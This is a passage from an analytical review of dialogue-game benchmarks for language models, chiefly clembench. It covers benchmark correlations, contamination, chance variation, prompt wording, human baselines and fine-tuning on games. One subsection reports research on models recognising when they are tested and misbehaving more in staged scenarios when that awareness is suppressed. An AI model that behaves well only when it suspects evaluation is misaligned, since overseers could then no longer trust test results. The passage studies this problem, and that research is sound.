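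The BrowseComp figure is no steadier. DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 and Claude all score between 82.7 and 83.7 on it, and tau would rise from 0.00 to 0.40 if GPT-5.4 had scored just over one point higher. The companies reported these scores themselves and tested their models in different ways, so a one-point difference is meaningless. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same effect among benchmarks for models that grade other models' answers. The scores of 21 models fell within a range of 13.5 points on one benchmark and 60.4 on another, so small differences in score on the first led to large changes in rank.

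Adding the weaker models raises the agreement with GPQA Diamond from 0.40 to 0.71 and with HLE from 0.20 to 0.62. These models do badly at both the games and the questions, which again reflects general strength. The choice of models therefore largely determines whether clembench appears to duplicate a science exam or to measure something different.

### Games and cognitive tests

In 2025, Momentè and colleagues took a more informative approach, comparing both games and question-answering benchmarks with tests of narrower abilities to find out which abilities each kind of evaluation depends on. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, all of which scored above 70% on the instruction-following test IFEval. The question-answering benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and BBH, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks. The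 games were the original clembench set.

Their first finding was that games separate models more clearly than question sets do. Among the Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones generally did better on both, but size made much more difference in most of the games. The pattern was less consistent among the OLMo-2 models. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, got similar results on MMLU and BBH but very different ones in the drawing game, Private/Shared and the two versions of Wordle with a clue. Size can't explain that difference, so the games measure something that the question sets don't.

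A game can also separate models clearly because one of them aborts half its episodes over a missing tag, so the difference in scores might not reflect conversational ability. Momentè and colleagues' score for a game combines the quality of play with the share of episodes completed, so a model can lose points either by playing badly or by failing to complete episodes. They also had to leave plain Wordle and the drawing game out of their detailed correlations because the models did so badly at them.

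The second finding concerns the narrower tests. The table gives Kendall's tau between several of them and two of the larger evaluations. Asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

| Test | What the model does | MMLU | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Says whether a letter matches the one three places earlier | 0.50 | 0.62* |
| Emotional intelligence | Rates a character's emotions in a short dialogue | 0.36 | 0.98* |
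| Theory of mind | Says whether a character knows a fact | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Logical reasoning | Draws conclusions from a text | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics | Interprets irony, metaphor and indirect speech | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| IFEval | Follows instructions that a program can check | 0.64* | 0.69* |

Momentè and colleagues report that working memory and emotional intelligence correlate significantly only with games. The evidence for working memory is thin. Eight models make 28 pairs, and a tau of 0.50 means that MMLU and the memory test rank 21 of them in the same order. The tau of 0.62 for the game Private/Shared corresponds to 22 of 27 pairs, if two models tied on it. Only the second correlation is significant, but the two hardly differ. About four of the full set of 84 coefficients would also pass the significance threshold by chance if nothing were related.

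Private/Shared has a correlation of only 0.33 with the theory-of-mind test, scarcely higher than with MMLU, which counts against the claim that it tests knowledge of other agents. The theory-of-mind test tells a model, for example, that a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips and asks whether Mary is likely to be aware of it. Private/Shared seems to require the same ability, since the model has to keep track of what a travel agent knows. Yet the theory-of-mind test has a significant correlation of 0.69 with the version of Wordle that includes a critic. Private/Shared's near-perfect correlation with emotional intelligence is just as odd, since the travel game involves no emotions.

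The way the models gave their answers may explain some of this. In the tests of working memory and emotional intelligence, as in the games, the model had to write a reply that a program could read. For theory of mind, logic and pragmatics, the researchers instead checked how much probability the model gave to the correct option, so it couldn't fail by phrasing an answer badly. The correlations with Private/Shared are high for the first group and low for the second. However, the tests of planning and causal reasoning also needed written replies and barely correlate with Private/Shared. Still, with eight models, the ability to write replies in the required format is at least as plausible an explanation for the high correlations as emotional intelligence.

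The narrow tests may also not measure the abilities they are named for, because several of them adapt tests made for people. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that such tests are calibrated on a human population and may lose their validity outside it, and compares their use on language models to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The memory test, for example, is hard for people because they have to hold the last three letters in mind while new ones arrive. A language model can normally look back at the earlier letters in its prompt, so its mistakes must have some other cause. Momentè and colleagues largely agree. They call their own analysis speculative and ask for new tests designed for language models, along with studies of how the models work internally.

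These tests would be most useful with many more models of similar size. The study gives reasonable evidence that games and question sets measure partly different things, but it doesn't show what the difference is.

### Do game scores predict performance at real work?

Beyer and colleagues believe that clembench is a good basis for choosing a model to build into an interactive product. This is a claim about criterion validity, and very little evidence exists for or against it. No published study appears to compare models' scores in dialogue games with how well the same models perform as assistants or agents for real users.

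The comparison with LM Arena comes closest, because its users bring their own requests, which Schlangen and colleagues name as the main strength of such sites. But users can prefer one reply to another even if neither gets the job done. Kearns also mentions a 2025 study which found that companies had distorted LM Arena's ranking by reporting results selectively.

BrowseComp tests something nearer to an agent's work, but its tau of 0.00 is only weak evidence that games can't predict such work. Tau is higher for three other tests whose scores Hakimov and colleagues list. Five of their models, with Qwen3.6 in place of Nemotron, have published results on SWE-Pro, a test of software engineering, and on Toolathlon and MCP Atlas, which test the use of software tools. For these models, tau with the English clemscore works out at 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, respectively. These figures are as fragile as the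 others, so they don't establish that games predict such work.

GPT-5.4 beats Claude Opus 4.8 by seven points in the games but scores below it on all three of these tests, and on MCP Atlas it also scores below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek. Choosing among these models by clemscore alone would therefore have meant picking the wrong one for those tasks. For GDPval, a test based on professional work, Hakimov and colleagues list scores for only two of their nine models, too few for any comparison.

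Research on other kinds of games has the same gap. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) compared models' results in a set of games with their results on 20 established benchmarks. It found, for example, that models that did well at the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban also tended to score high in mathematics and coding. The comparison does not show whether the games or the benchmarks predict how well models do useful work. Research in medicine gives a reason for caution. According to *Gold vs. Translation*, researchers found in 2025 that high scores on medical exam questions did not predict how well models handled real clinical records, even though the exams appear to measure medical ability.

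A proper study would start with at least 15 models and measure an outcome outside the laboratory, such as the share of customers whose problem a model resolves. It would then need to allow for general strength, for instance by fitting

success rate = a + b × static benchmark score + c × game score

If c were clearly above zero, the games would give a company information that it could not get from a cheaper set of questions. If c were close to zero, high game scores would still correlate with good performance, but only because strong models tend to be good at both. The games are cheap enough to run for such a study, and many companies already record whether their assistants solve customers' problems. The main obstacle is probably getting access to those records for enough different models.

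## Leaked material, chance variation and ceiling effects

A game that tests the right ability can still produce a misleading score if the model has already seen the answers. Researchers call this contamination. It is a chronic problem for static benchmarks because their questions and reference answers end up on web pages that companies use to train new models.

### New words, public transcripts

Researchers can replace a game's instances and keep its rules. In 2024, Beyer and colleagues did this for every clembench game. They drew new Wordle targets from an existing pool, chose new Taboo words partly by hand and made new grids for the drawing game. The old and new sets gave similar rankings of the 19 models that had played both, with a Kendall's tau of 0.71. Beyer and colleagues took this as a sign that clembench measures skill at the games rather than knowledge of particular instances.

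They may be right, but a stable ranking is weak evidence for their claim. The team also corrected parsing and scoring rules, so the rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the new instances. And if every model had memorised the old instances equally well, the ranking would have stayed the same. A better test is whether models that could have seen the old instances lost points on the new ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost almost ten points, but it can hardly have memorised the old instances, since the public clembench code dates from the same month. OpenChat 3.5, an open-weight model that first appears in the November 2023 results, had more opportunity to see them and gained four points. These two cases show no sign of leakage, though the new scoring rules could have masked it.

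Leakage has become easier since then. Schlangen and colleagues publish the games, the instances and more than three gigabytes of transcripts so that anyone can check the results. The word lists in the 30-language study also come from public sources, including Wikipedia. Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the ability to play can't leak. They write that a memorised Wordle target doesn't help a model that can't follow the feedback over five turns.

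This is a good argument for plain Wordle. The opening prompt is the same whatever the target, so a model that has memorised the whole list still needs the feedback to find the right word. Knowing the list does narrow the search, however. The study's easy list has 100 targets for each language, so a player who knows it starts with log₂100, or 6.6 bits of uncertainty, compared with 11 bits for someone choosing among 2,000 common words.

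The argument fails when a model can recognise the instance from its prompt. In Wordle with a clue, a model that has memorised the clue and its answer can win on the first guess, before receiving any feedback. A Taboo describer sees the target and the forbidden words, so it could repeat a clue that worked in a published transcript. In Deal or No Deal, a model that recognised its own item values might also recall its partner's secret ones.

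New instances remove these advantages, but not a model's familiarity with the game itself. Transcripts also show which tags and moves the game master accepts. A model trained on them may complete more episodes even with words it has never seen. Its percentage played would then be weaker evidence of how it handles unfamiliar rules, and researchers would need a new game to test that.

Studies of published video games give some direct evidence that knowing a game's content is different from playing it well. *FlashAdventure* (2025) quizzed two models about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination or made things up in three of ten questions, and in one case it knew what to do but failed to do it during play. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of contamination and played better. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) checked for memorised text in *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game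 whose dialogue is widely available online. A correlation that pointed to memorisation disappeared once the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and made the models reason. The models' ranking then matched the judged quality of their reasoning. Disguising familiar material takes less work than writing a new game and could also work for Taboo clues.

### How much of a score is luck

A language model can give different replies to the same prompt because a program usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If p is a token's original probability and T is the temperature,

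new probability = p^(1/T) / sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Suppose a Taboo guesser gives "eyesore" a probability of 80% and "ugly" 20%. At temperature 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 they become 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become 67% and 33%. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token. Chalamalasetti and colleagues used that setting in 2023, while Hakimov and colleagues used a temperature of 1 in 2026.

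Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MEMO* that small early differences between runs compound over the turns of a game, and that each player's deviations also affect the other. For example, a wrong first guess leads to a different second clue, which leads to a different second guess. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because some models' output still varies.

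Even a model that always replied identically would have an uncertain score, because another set of words might have suited it better or worse. Suppose a model wins 80% of 30 episodes. The standard error, which measures how far such a result typically falls from the long-run rate, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about ±14 percentage points, so the long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many episodes. The table shows the same calculation for games in the 30-language study, assuming an 80% success rate in each.

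| Game | Episodes per language | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 10 | ±25 |
| Taboo | 20 | ±18 |
| Reference game | 30 | ±14 |
| Map navigation | 50 | ±11 |
| Average of all 14 games | 400 | ±4 |

These margins apply to games that a player either wins or loses. Scores usually vary less in games that give partial marks. All models also play the same instances, so comparing two models instance by instance removes some of the chance variation that comes from which instances were chosen.

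Schlangen and colleagues expect slight differences between replies to have little effect on final scores, because these average many instances. That is reasonable for the overall score but not for a single game. Hakimov and colleagues ran each language only once, without a fixed random seed, and warn against interpreting small differences. In English, GLM-5.2 (65.6) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (64.8) are effectively tied. Chance alone probably doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 7.4-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8, although about half of that lead comes from Claude's oddly low score in the English drawing game.

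Competitive games need even more play to distinguish models of similar skill. A model with a 50-point Elo lead wins about 57% of the time. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) calculate that two models would have to play each other at least 356 times to establish such a lead from their win rate alone. Each pair in their study played each type of game only 10 to 18 times, so the paper makes no claims about individual pairs.

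Xie and colleagues report a much larger spread between runs. For GPT-4o-mini with its default prompt, the standard deviation across runs was 45% of its mean win rate. That figure probably exaggerates the instability. The model won only 0.3% of its games of Briscola, a card game, so a single extra win there greatly changes its win rate in relative terms.

### Changing the wording of the rules

Every model gets the same prompt in clembench, but that prompt may happen to suit one model, and another wording of the same rules might produce a different ranking. Running more episodes with the same prompt can't correct for this.

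Xie and colleagues tested this with Kuhn Poker, a betting game with three cards. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, played round-robin tournaments under five prompts with the same rules. Pairs of models often swapped order from one prompt to another. The prompts differ greatly in style, though Xie and colleagues describe them as nearly equivalent. One casts the player as a gladiator and describes a bet as launching an assault, while another is a friendly invitation to a game night. A model could reasonably take the first as advice to bet aggressively. Luck would also change the order of closely matched models to some extent, so the reversals should be compared with those between repeated tournaments under a single prompt.

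Pechon-Elkins and Chun measured the effect on bluffing. In their game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other player's claim. They wrote the rules as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal description, and as a bare list of payoffs. The table shows how often each model bluffed when its number was 3 or lower, based on about 100 moves per entry.

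| Model | Story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

Under the first prompt, GPT-4o-mini looks far more honest than Claude. Under the other two, it bluffs slightly more. The framing may not be the whole explanation, since only the story uses the word "bluff", and the other versions remind players each round which claims they can make. (The first release of the study reported no bluffing at all under the reworded prompts, but that was an error in the analysis.)

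These results measure how often a model bluffs, not how well it plays, and none of the tests reworded a clembench game. But they agree with research on static tests. Pechon-Elkins and Chun cite a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes such as spacing and capitalisation moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points. The sensible precaution is to write several versions of each game's prompt and report the range of scores. A full clembench run with five versions would cost five times as much, but even a trial with two or three games would show whether the ranking depends on the wording.

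### The human baseline and the best models

In 2024, Beyer and colleagues played the games themselves to measure how well people do. They paired up so that nobody played a game whose instances they had helped to create, and played 10 to 15 episodes of each game. They completed every episode and scored 72 in Wordle, 80.5 in Taboo, 95.2 in the drawing game and 100 in the reference game, for an average of 86.93.

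Schlangen and colleagues later call this "average human performance", but Beyer and colleagues describe it as the performance of experts, since they knew all the games well. Ordinary players might do worse. The sample is also small. Someone who picks the right grid 82% of the time in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

The table sets this baseline beside the best published results.

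| Date | Player | Score | What the score covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 59.49 | Clemscore, original games |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 60.90 | Clemscore, original games |
| May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 58.30 | Clemscore, new instances and corrected rules |
| May 2024 | Beyer and colleagues | 86.93 | Quality in four games, all episodes completed |
| July 2025 | o3-mini | 82.23 | Quality in the same four games, completed episodes only |
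| August 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | Clemscore in English, 14 games |

The two scores from 2023 are roughly comparable. The benchmark gained games and changed its rules between the scores of 58.30 and 91.8, so the rise is not a reliable measure of progress. The Wordle scoring formula had evidently changed by the time people played, since a score of 72 was almost impossible under the old one.

The fairest comparison with the 86.93 uses only the four games that people played. GPT-5.4's quality scores in these games must be at least as high as its clemscores, because aborted episodes can only lower a clemscore.

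| Game | Human players, 2024 | GPT-5.4 in English, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 in English, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | 72 | 64 | 56 |
| Taboo | 80.5 | 95 | 98 |
| Drawing | 95.2 | 100 | 45 |
| Reference game | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 86.9 | 89.8 | 74.8 |

GPT-5.4 has caught up with the human experts overall and trails them only in Wordle. Its overall lead of three points could be due to chance, and the game instances differ. In Taboo, it also had the advantage of playing with a copy of itself, while each human describer played with another person. Even so, Beyer and colleagues' 2024 claim that people do substantially better than the best models no longer holds for these games.

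### Running out of room

A test stops being informative about the best models once they get nearly everything right. In English, GPT-5.4 scores 95 or more in nine of the 14 games, and almost two thirds of the points it loses come from Wordle and the map game about how rooms connect. Any gain in a newer model's overall score will therefore come mostly from those two games, whatever else it does better. Chance also matters more when scores are near the maximum. If two models score 97 and 100 in a game with 30 episodes, the whole difference may come from one unlucky episode.

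Models with public weights are much further from the benchmark's ceiling, with English scores ranging from 21.4 to 68.2, so the benchmark can still show large differences between them and progress as they improve.

In 2024, Beyer and colleagues wrote of "a certain saturation in achievable performance" because the top score had not risen for a year. They meant that models had stopped improving, not that the games had become too easy, and later models soon scored higher. The problem now is that top scores are approaching the maximum. It may get worse because, according to the clembench web page, new models will be added continuously but new games less often.

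Designers can make games harder by using rarer words. Hakimov and colleagues, for example, sort Wordle targets into an easy list of the 100 most frequent nouns and a medium list of the rest. Designers can also require a different kind of reasoning, as in the map game about how rooms connect. Schlangen and colleagues note that their software can also connect to complex environments such as AI2-THOR, a simulated home where players can move around and handle objects.

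Extra difficulty is only useful if skill can overcome it. Very obscure target words in Wordle would lower everyone's score, but much of the drop would be due to luck or vocabulary. This is a good reason to have people play each new game as well. Competitive games have no fixed ceiling because the opponents improve along with the models, but their results depend on who takes part.

### Do models know that they are being tested?

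Models can sometimes tell a test from real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings of this, including that Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised tests of its alignment and often understood exactly what they were for. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less likely to mention being tested. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some staged situations that gave it the chance.

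The same 2026 study looked for such remarks in its own tests and found that leading models very rarely made them. Models may have recognised the tests more often than this, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

None of this research used dialogue games, so it is unknown whether recognising a test changes how a model plays Taboo. The game is plainly artificial. The guesser's prompt begins, "You are playing a collaborative word guessing game", and users wouldn't normally send such a message with a fixed format for replies. Recognising the test probably does little harm when the aim is to measure ability, because a model can't describe a word better than it knows how to. It could still try less hard or harder than usual, since encouragement had a modest effect in Everitt and colleagues' tower-building tests.

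Recognition matters more when researchers want to learn about honesty or cooperation, since a model could behave well only because it suspects a test. Researchers could study this with Deal or No Deal by giving a model the same items and values twice, once as a game and once as a purchase it is handling for a customer, with no mention of players or points. If the model misstated its interests in only one version, the game result would be a poor guide to how it negotiates for real customers.

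## What happens when models are trained on the games

After a language model has been trained on dialogue games, testing it on other tasks can show whether it has gained more than skill at those games. If practice at Taboo also makes a model better at unfamiliar games and ordinary questions, Taboo probably draws on abilities that other tasks need. If only the Taboo score rises, a model can evidently earn a high score through skill at Taboo alone. That would cast doubt on the scores of models that have practised the game, but not on those of models that haven't.

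### From a finished game to a training signal

A finished episode leaves a transcript and a score, which are enough to train a model. Horst and colleagues built the training environment Playpen on top of clembench and call this signal dialogue game feedback. They split each transcript into what each player saw and wrote, so an episode of Taboo gives one training conversation for the describer and one for the guesser. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make some replies more likely and others less likely, and they tested three ways of choosing those replies.

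Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. The researchers collect transcripts from many models, discard the lost and aborted episodes, and train the model to give a higher probability to each token the successful player wrote. Playpen's training set has 7,079 examples, taken from about 2,000 conversations.

However, models can also succeed by luck. In old transcripts of the reference game, the describer called the target "Filled as T" in about 53% of the successful episodes. The phrase came from an example in the prompt, and none of the grids looked like a T, so many of these successes were lucky guesses. Horst and colleagues left these transcripts out because a model trained on them would have learned to copy the mistake.

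Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of better and worse replies to the same situation. In one pair, the target word is "transit". The successful describer's last clue is "Often has fixed routes and schedules", while the unsuccessful one describes a shorter journey within a city. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

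Here p is the probability the model now gives a reply, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so it also falls when both replies become less likely, as long as the worse one drops further. The lost probability may go to replies that are worse than either. Horst and colleagues suspect that this problem, known as likelihood displacement, hurt their DPO models.

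In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model learns from its own play:

1. The model plays the same instance several times, eight in Playpen, with some randomness in its replies.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward based on the game's quality score.
3. Each attempt gets a relative score: its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the replies in attempts with positive scores more likely and those in attempts with negative scores less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

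Suppose a model makes four attempts at one instance of Taboo. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the first guess | 1 | 0.625 | 1.51 |
| Right on the second guess | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.30 |
| Three wrong guesses | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |
| Aborted | 0 | −0.375 | −0.90 |

Losing and breaking the rules earn the same reward here, although clembench scores them separately. The model would have learned nothing if all four attempts had earned the same reward, so GRPO needs instances that the model plays well on some attempts and badly on others.

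In most two-player games, Horst and colleagues trained only one role with GRPO and had GPT-4o-mini play the other. In Taboo, for example, the model practised guessing but never describing. If both players had been learning, the best move in each role would have kept changing as the partner's play changed.

### What Playpen found

In their main experiments, Horst and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small instruction-tuned model, on the seven original clembench games. They tested it on new instances of those games and on other games it hadn't been trained on, including Codenames, a text adventure and three map games. They count eight held-out games but name and report only seven.

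The table gives clemscores, with the percentage played and the quality score in brackets. "Question sets" is the average score on BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Training | Practised games, new instances | New games | Question sets | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 (58.5 / 33.2) | 24.6 (54.5 / 45.1) | 41.9 | 76.9 |
| SFT | 40.1 (70.5 / 56.9) | 22.5 (50.6 / 44.6) | 30.0 | 67.3 |
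| SFT, then DPO on whole dialogues | 32.3 (63.5 / 50.9) | 19.5 (51.7 / 37.7) | 26.6 | 68.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on single turns | 33.3 (71.9 / 46.3) | 21.0 (48.3 / 43.4) | 29.0 | 70.8 |
| GRPO | 24.9 (57.6 / 43.3) | 33.9 (67.4 / 50.3) | 41.5 | 76.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.3 (63.2 / 38.4) | 31.8 (67.3 / 47.3) | 42.8 | 75.8 |

(The published paper gives higher clemscores for DPO on single turns, 39.65 and 23.81, but they don't match its own percentages and quality scores. That row therefore comes from the preprint by Horst and colleagues, where the figures agree.)

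Imitation doubled the model's score on new instances, and the model followed the rules more often and played better. None of these gains carried over to new games, and the model lost 12 points on the question sets and almost 10 on IFEval. Horst and colleagues' claim that imitation harmed other skills is slightly too broad, because scores on their tests of reasoning, social understanding and grammar rose by one to two points.

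The fall on IFEval matters most for interpreting the games. After imitation training, the model completed more episodes of the games it had practised but followed fewer instructions on IFEval, so its percentage played doesn't measure instruction following in general.

Private/Shared is an even clearer example. Imitation raised the 8B model's quality score in the game from 23 to 97, and the model completed every episode. GPT-5.4 scored about the same on a later version of the game. Yet the 8B model's average on four tests of social understanding, including one on theory of mind, rose by only about two points. The model had learned to track what a travel agent knows, but there is little sign that it got better at understanding what other people know.

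GRPO's gains were smaller on practised games but extended to new ones. Horst and colleagues call the gains balanced, and the tables support this in that scores on every other group of tests changed by less than a point. They also say GRPO taught general instruction following, but the unchanged IFEval score doesn't support that. When they ran GRPO after imitation, most of the gain on practised games disappeared.

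Oddly, GRPO helped more with games the model had never practised than with those it had. This is partly because the reward for Private/Shared ignored the side questions that mostly determine its quality score, and performance in that game dropped sharply. The model also trained with GPT-4o-mini as its partner but played the test games with a copy of itself.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Horst and colleagues found that using a different type of graphics processor could change some models' results by up to five points, although they used the same type for all the final tests. The two-point loss on new games after imitation could easily be noise.

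Results also depend on model size. Imitation raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's score on new games from 47.4 to 54.4, so gains from imitation can transfer. The model's question-set score still fell from 60.6 to 44.9. GRPO required too much compute to try at that size.

### Small models in the 2026 challenge

The LM Playschool competition, announced by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in *LM Playschool*, made transfer an explicit goal by asking participants to train models that do well in unseen dialogue games and keep their original language abilities. Two studies from August 2026 describe entries based on Qwen3.5-2B. The table shows the entries' results on the small public set that the teams used during development.

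| Study | Stage | Played (%) | Quality | Clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First Make It Playable* | Before training | 28.57 | 41.70 | 11.91 |
| | Imitating whole episodes | 85.60 | 53.46 | 45.76 |
| | Imitating single decisions | 83.77 | 63.65 | 53.32 |
| | Adding a teacher model's feedback | 83.30 | 68.57 | 57.12 |
| *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* | Before training | 30.95 | 42.15 | 13.05 |
| | Imitating whole episodes | 84.19 | 52.09 | 43.85 |
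| | DPO on Wordle moves | not reported | not reported | 48.52 |

Both trained models improved mainly by following the rules more often. Imitating successful episodes nearly tripled the percentage of episodes played to the end but raised the quality of play by only about a quarter. The true improvement in quality may be somewhat larger, because the trained models also finished episodes that the untrained one would have aborted, and these may well have been harder.

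The next stage in *First Make It Playable, Then Make It Good* split about 20,000 successful episodes into 106,000 single decisions, each pairing the history of a game with the player's next move. It gave slightly more weight to short, clean replies. Quality rose by ten points while the percentage played barely changed, so the gain came almost entirely from better play.

The weighting probably helped less than the clemscores suggest. With equal weights the clemscore was 46.18, seven points lower, but most of the weights were close to either 0.85 or 1, so such a large difference is surprising. Each score comes from one training run, and the public set has only 67 episodes, so luck may explain part of the gap.

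In the last stage, a larger model from the Gemma family graded 1,000 examples and wrote 100 faulty replies for the small model to correct, but it never suggested a new move. A matched run without this material scored 54.71, so the material added about 2.4 points, though this comparison again relies on single runs.

After the imitation stage, Li concentrated on Wordle. In each DPO pair, the better reply was a guess from a successful episode, and the worse one was the same reply with a deliberate fault, such as a repeated guess or a word cut to four letters. Another 77 pairs came from the model's own games. Before this training, the model repeated itself three times per completed episode of plain Wordle; afterwards, it no longer did. By the end of this stage it completed all three public episodes but won none. DPO had removed faults that a program can detect, but it had not taught the model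 to work out the word.

Training on comparisons of whole dialogues instead of single moves lowered the clemscore from 43.85 to 12.35, because the model began to write remarks before its moves and the game master rejected them.

Li then scaled back all the changes from training by 15% to preserve the model's general abilities. In the organisers' final test, the model averaged 44.14 on five question sets, against 44.24 before training, but some individual scores changed much more. Its score fell from 68.5 to 51.9 on IFEval and from 64.8 to 56.4 on a test of emotional intelligence, while it rose from 0 to 30.5 on BBH. The zero suggests that the untrained model's answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read, so at least part of the rise on BBH is probably due to formatting.

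### Results on games nobody had practised

The organisers also tested every entry on hidden games. The table includes the two entries above, two others that help interpret them, and some untrained models.

| Model | Clemscore, public games | Clemscore, unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, untrained | 10.67 | 3.72 |
| 2B, *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* | 38.92 | 7.88 |
| 2B, *First Make It Playable* | 46.66 | 10.25 |
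| 2B, imitation only (team DAIR) | 46.01 | 15.62 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | 26.66 | 17.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 31.91 | 24.91 |
| 9B, trained (team LLP) | 53.39 | 22.09 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 60.30 | 43.51 |

All four entries based on the 2B model improved on unseen games, but even the best stayed below the untrained 4B model. All seven entries based on larger models did worse on unseen games than the same models without training. The 2B model scored near zero before training, so it may have improved by learning the basics of taking part in any game, which the larger models had already learned.

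Li's results for individual games suggest that the transfer was narrow. Three variants of Wordle account for 82.5% of the improvement in the unseen games that improved. In another game, Chronicle, the model completed every episode before training and 3% afterward.

Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between individual roles in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. They trained 15 copies of Qwen3.5-4B, each on 585 transcripts of a single role, and tested every copy in all 15 roles. Training to describe grids in the drawing game raised the quality score for describing in the reference game by 20 points, but training in the reference game lowered the quality score in the drawing game by 13. Training on either role in Taboo made the model about 13 points worse in the other, which is some evidence against the idea that both roles test the same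 knowledge of words.

Momentè and colleagues conclude that spatial games transfer best, even to word games. This may be right, but each role had only 20 test instances, so a 20-point gain in the reference game is four extra correct choices. They also show that their best set of links between games beats 1,000 random sets. This is weak support, because a program chose those links for having the highest scores in the same data, so they would have beaten random sets even if every difference had been due to luck.

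### Does competitive play improve reasoning?

Some researchers claim that training on games can also improve performance on unrelated tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved along with it. Because some roles have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, the researchers scored each result relative to the average for that role in that game. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

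Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been instruction-tuned, from 34.0 to 44.5 across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Training it to imitate a larger model's games raised the average only to 39.7. The instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B gained just two points from self-play, from 23.9 to 25.9, and a model with earlier training in reasoning gained 1.4. This suggests that part of Qwen3-4B-Base's gain came from learning to reason step by step and finish with a clear answer, which the other models could already do.

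Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) later tried to reproduce the result in *Stratagem*, running SPIRAL's official code on the same base model. On AMC-23, a set of competition math problems, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained one 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The test has only 40 problems, so the drop amounts to two answers, but the large gain clearly did not appear. Feng and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from SPIRAL.

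In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared different sources of training text while keeping the base model and the amount of text the same. They trained the model on each source to imitate a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and tested it on 13 reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Imitation on SPIRAL's three games | 60.6 |
| Imitation on reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
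| Imitation on a larger collection of generated games | 62.5 |
| The same collection, followed by self-play | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement evidently came from copying a stronger model's reasoning, and copying it on SPIRAL's three games worked no better than copying it on ordinary problems. The control tested imitation, so it doesn't directly test SPIRAL's self-play. The last two rows are consistent with a modest benefit from varied games and from self-play.

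### Reading the score of a model that may have practised

When a model has trained on the games, a high score is good evidence that it can play those games but weak evidence of broader ability. The trained 9B model in the LM Playschool table scores 21 points higher than its untrained version on public games but three points lower on unseen ones. The 2B model from *First Make It Playable* beats the untrained 9B model by 15 points on public games but scores less than half as much as that model on unseen ones.

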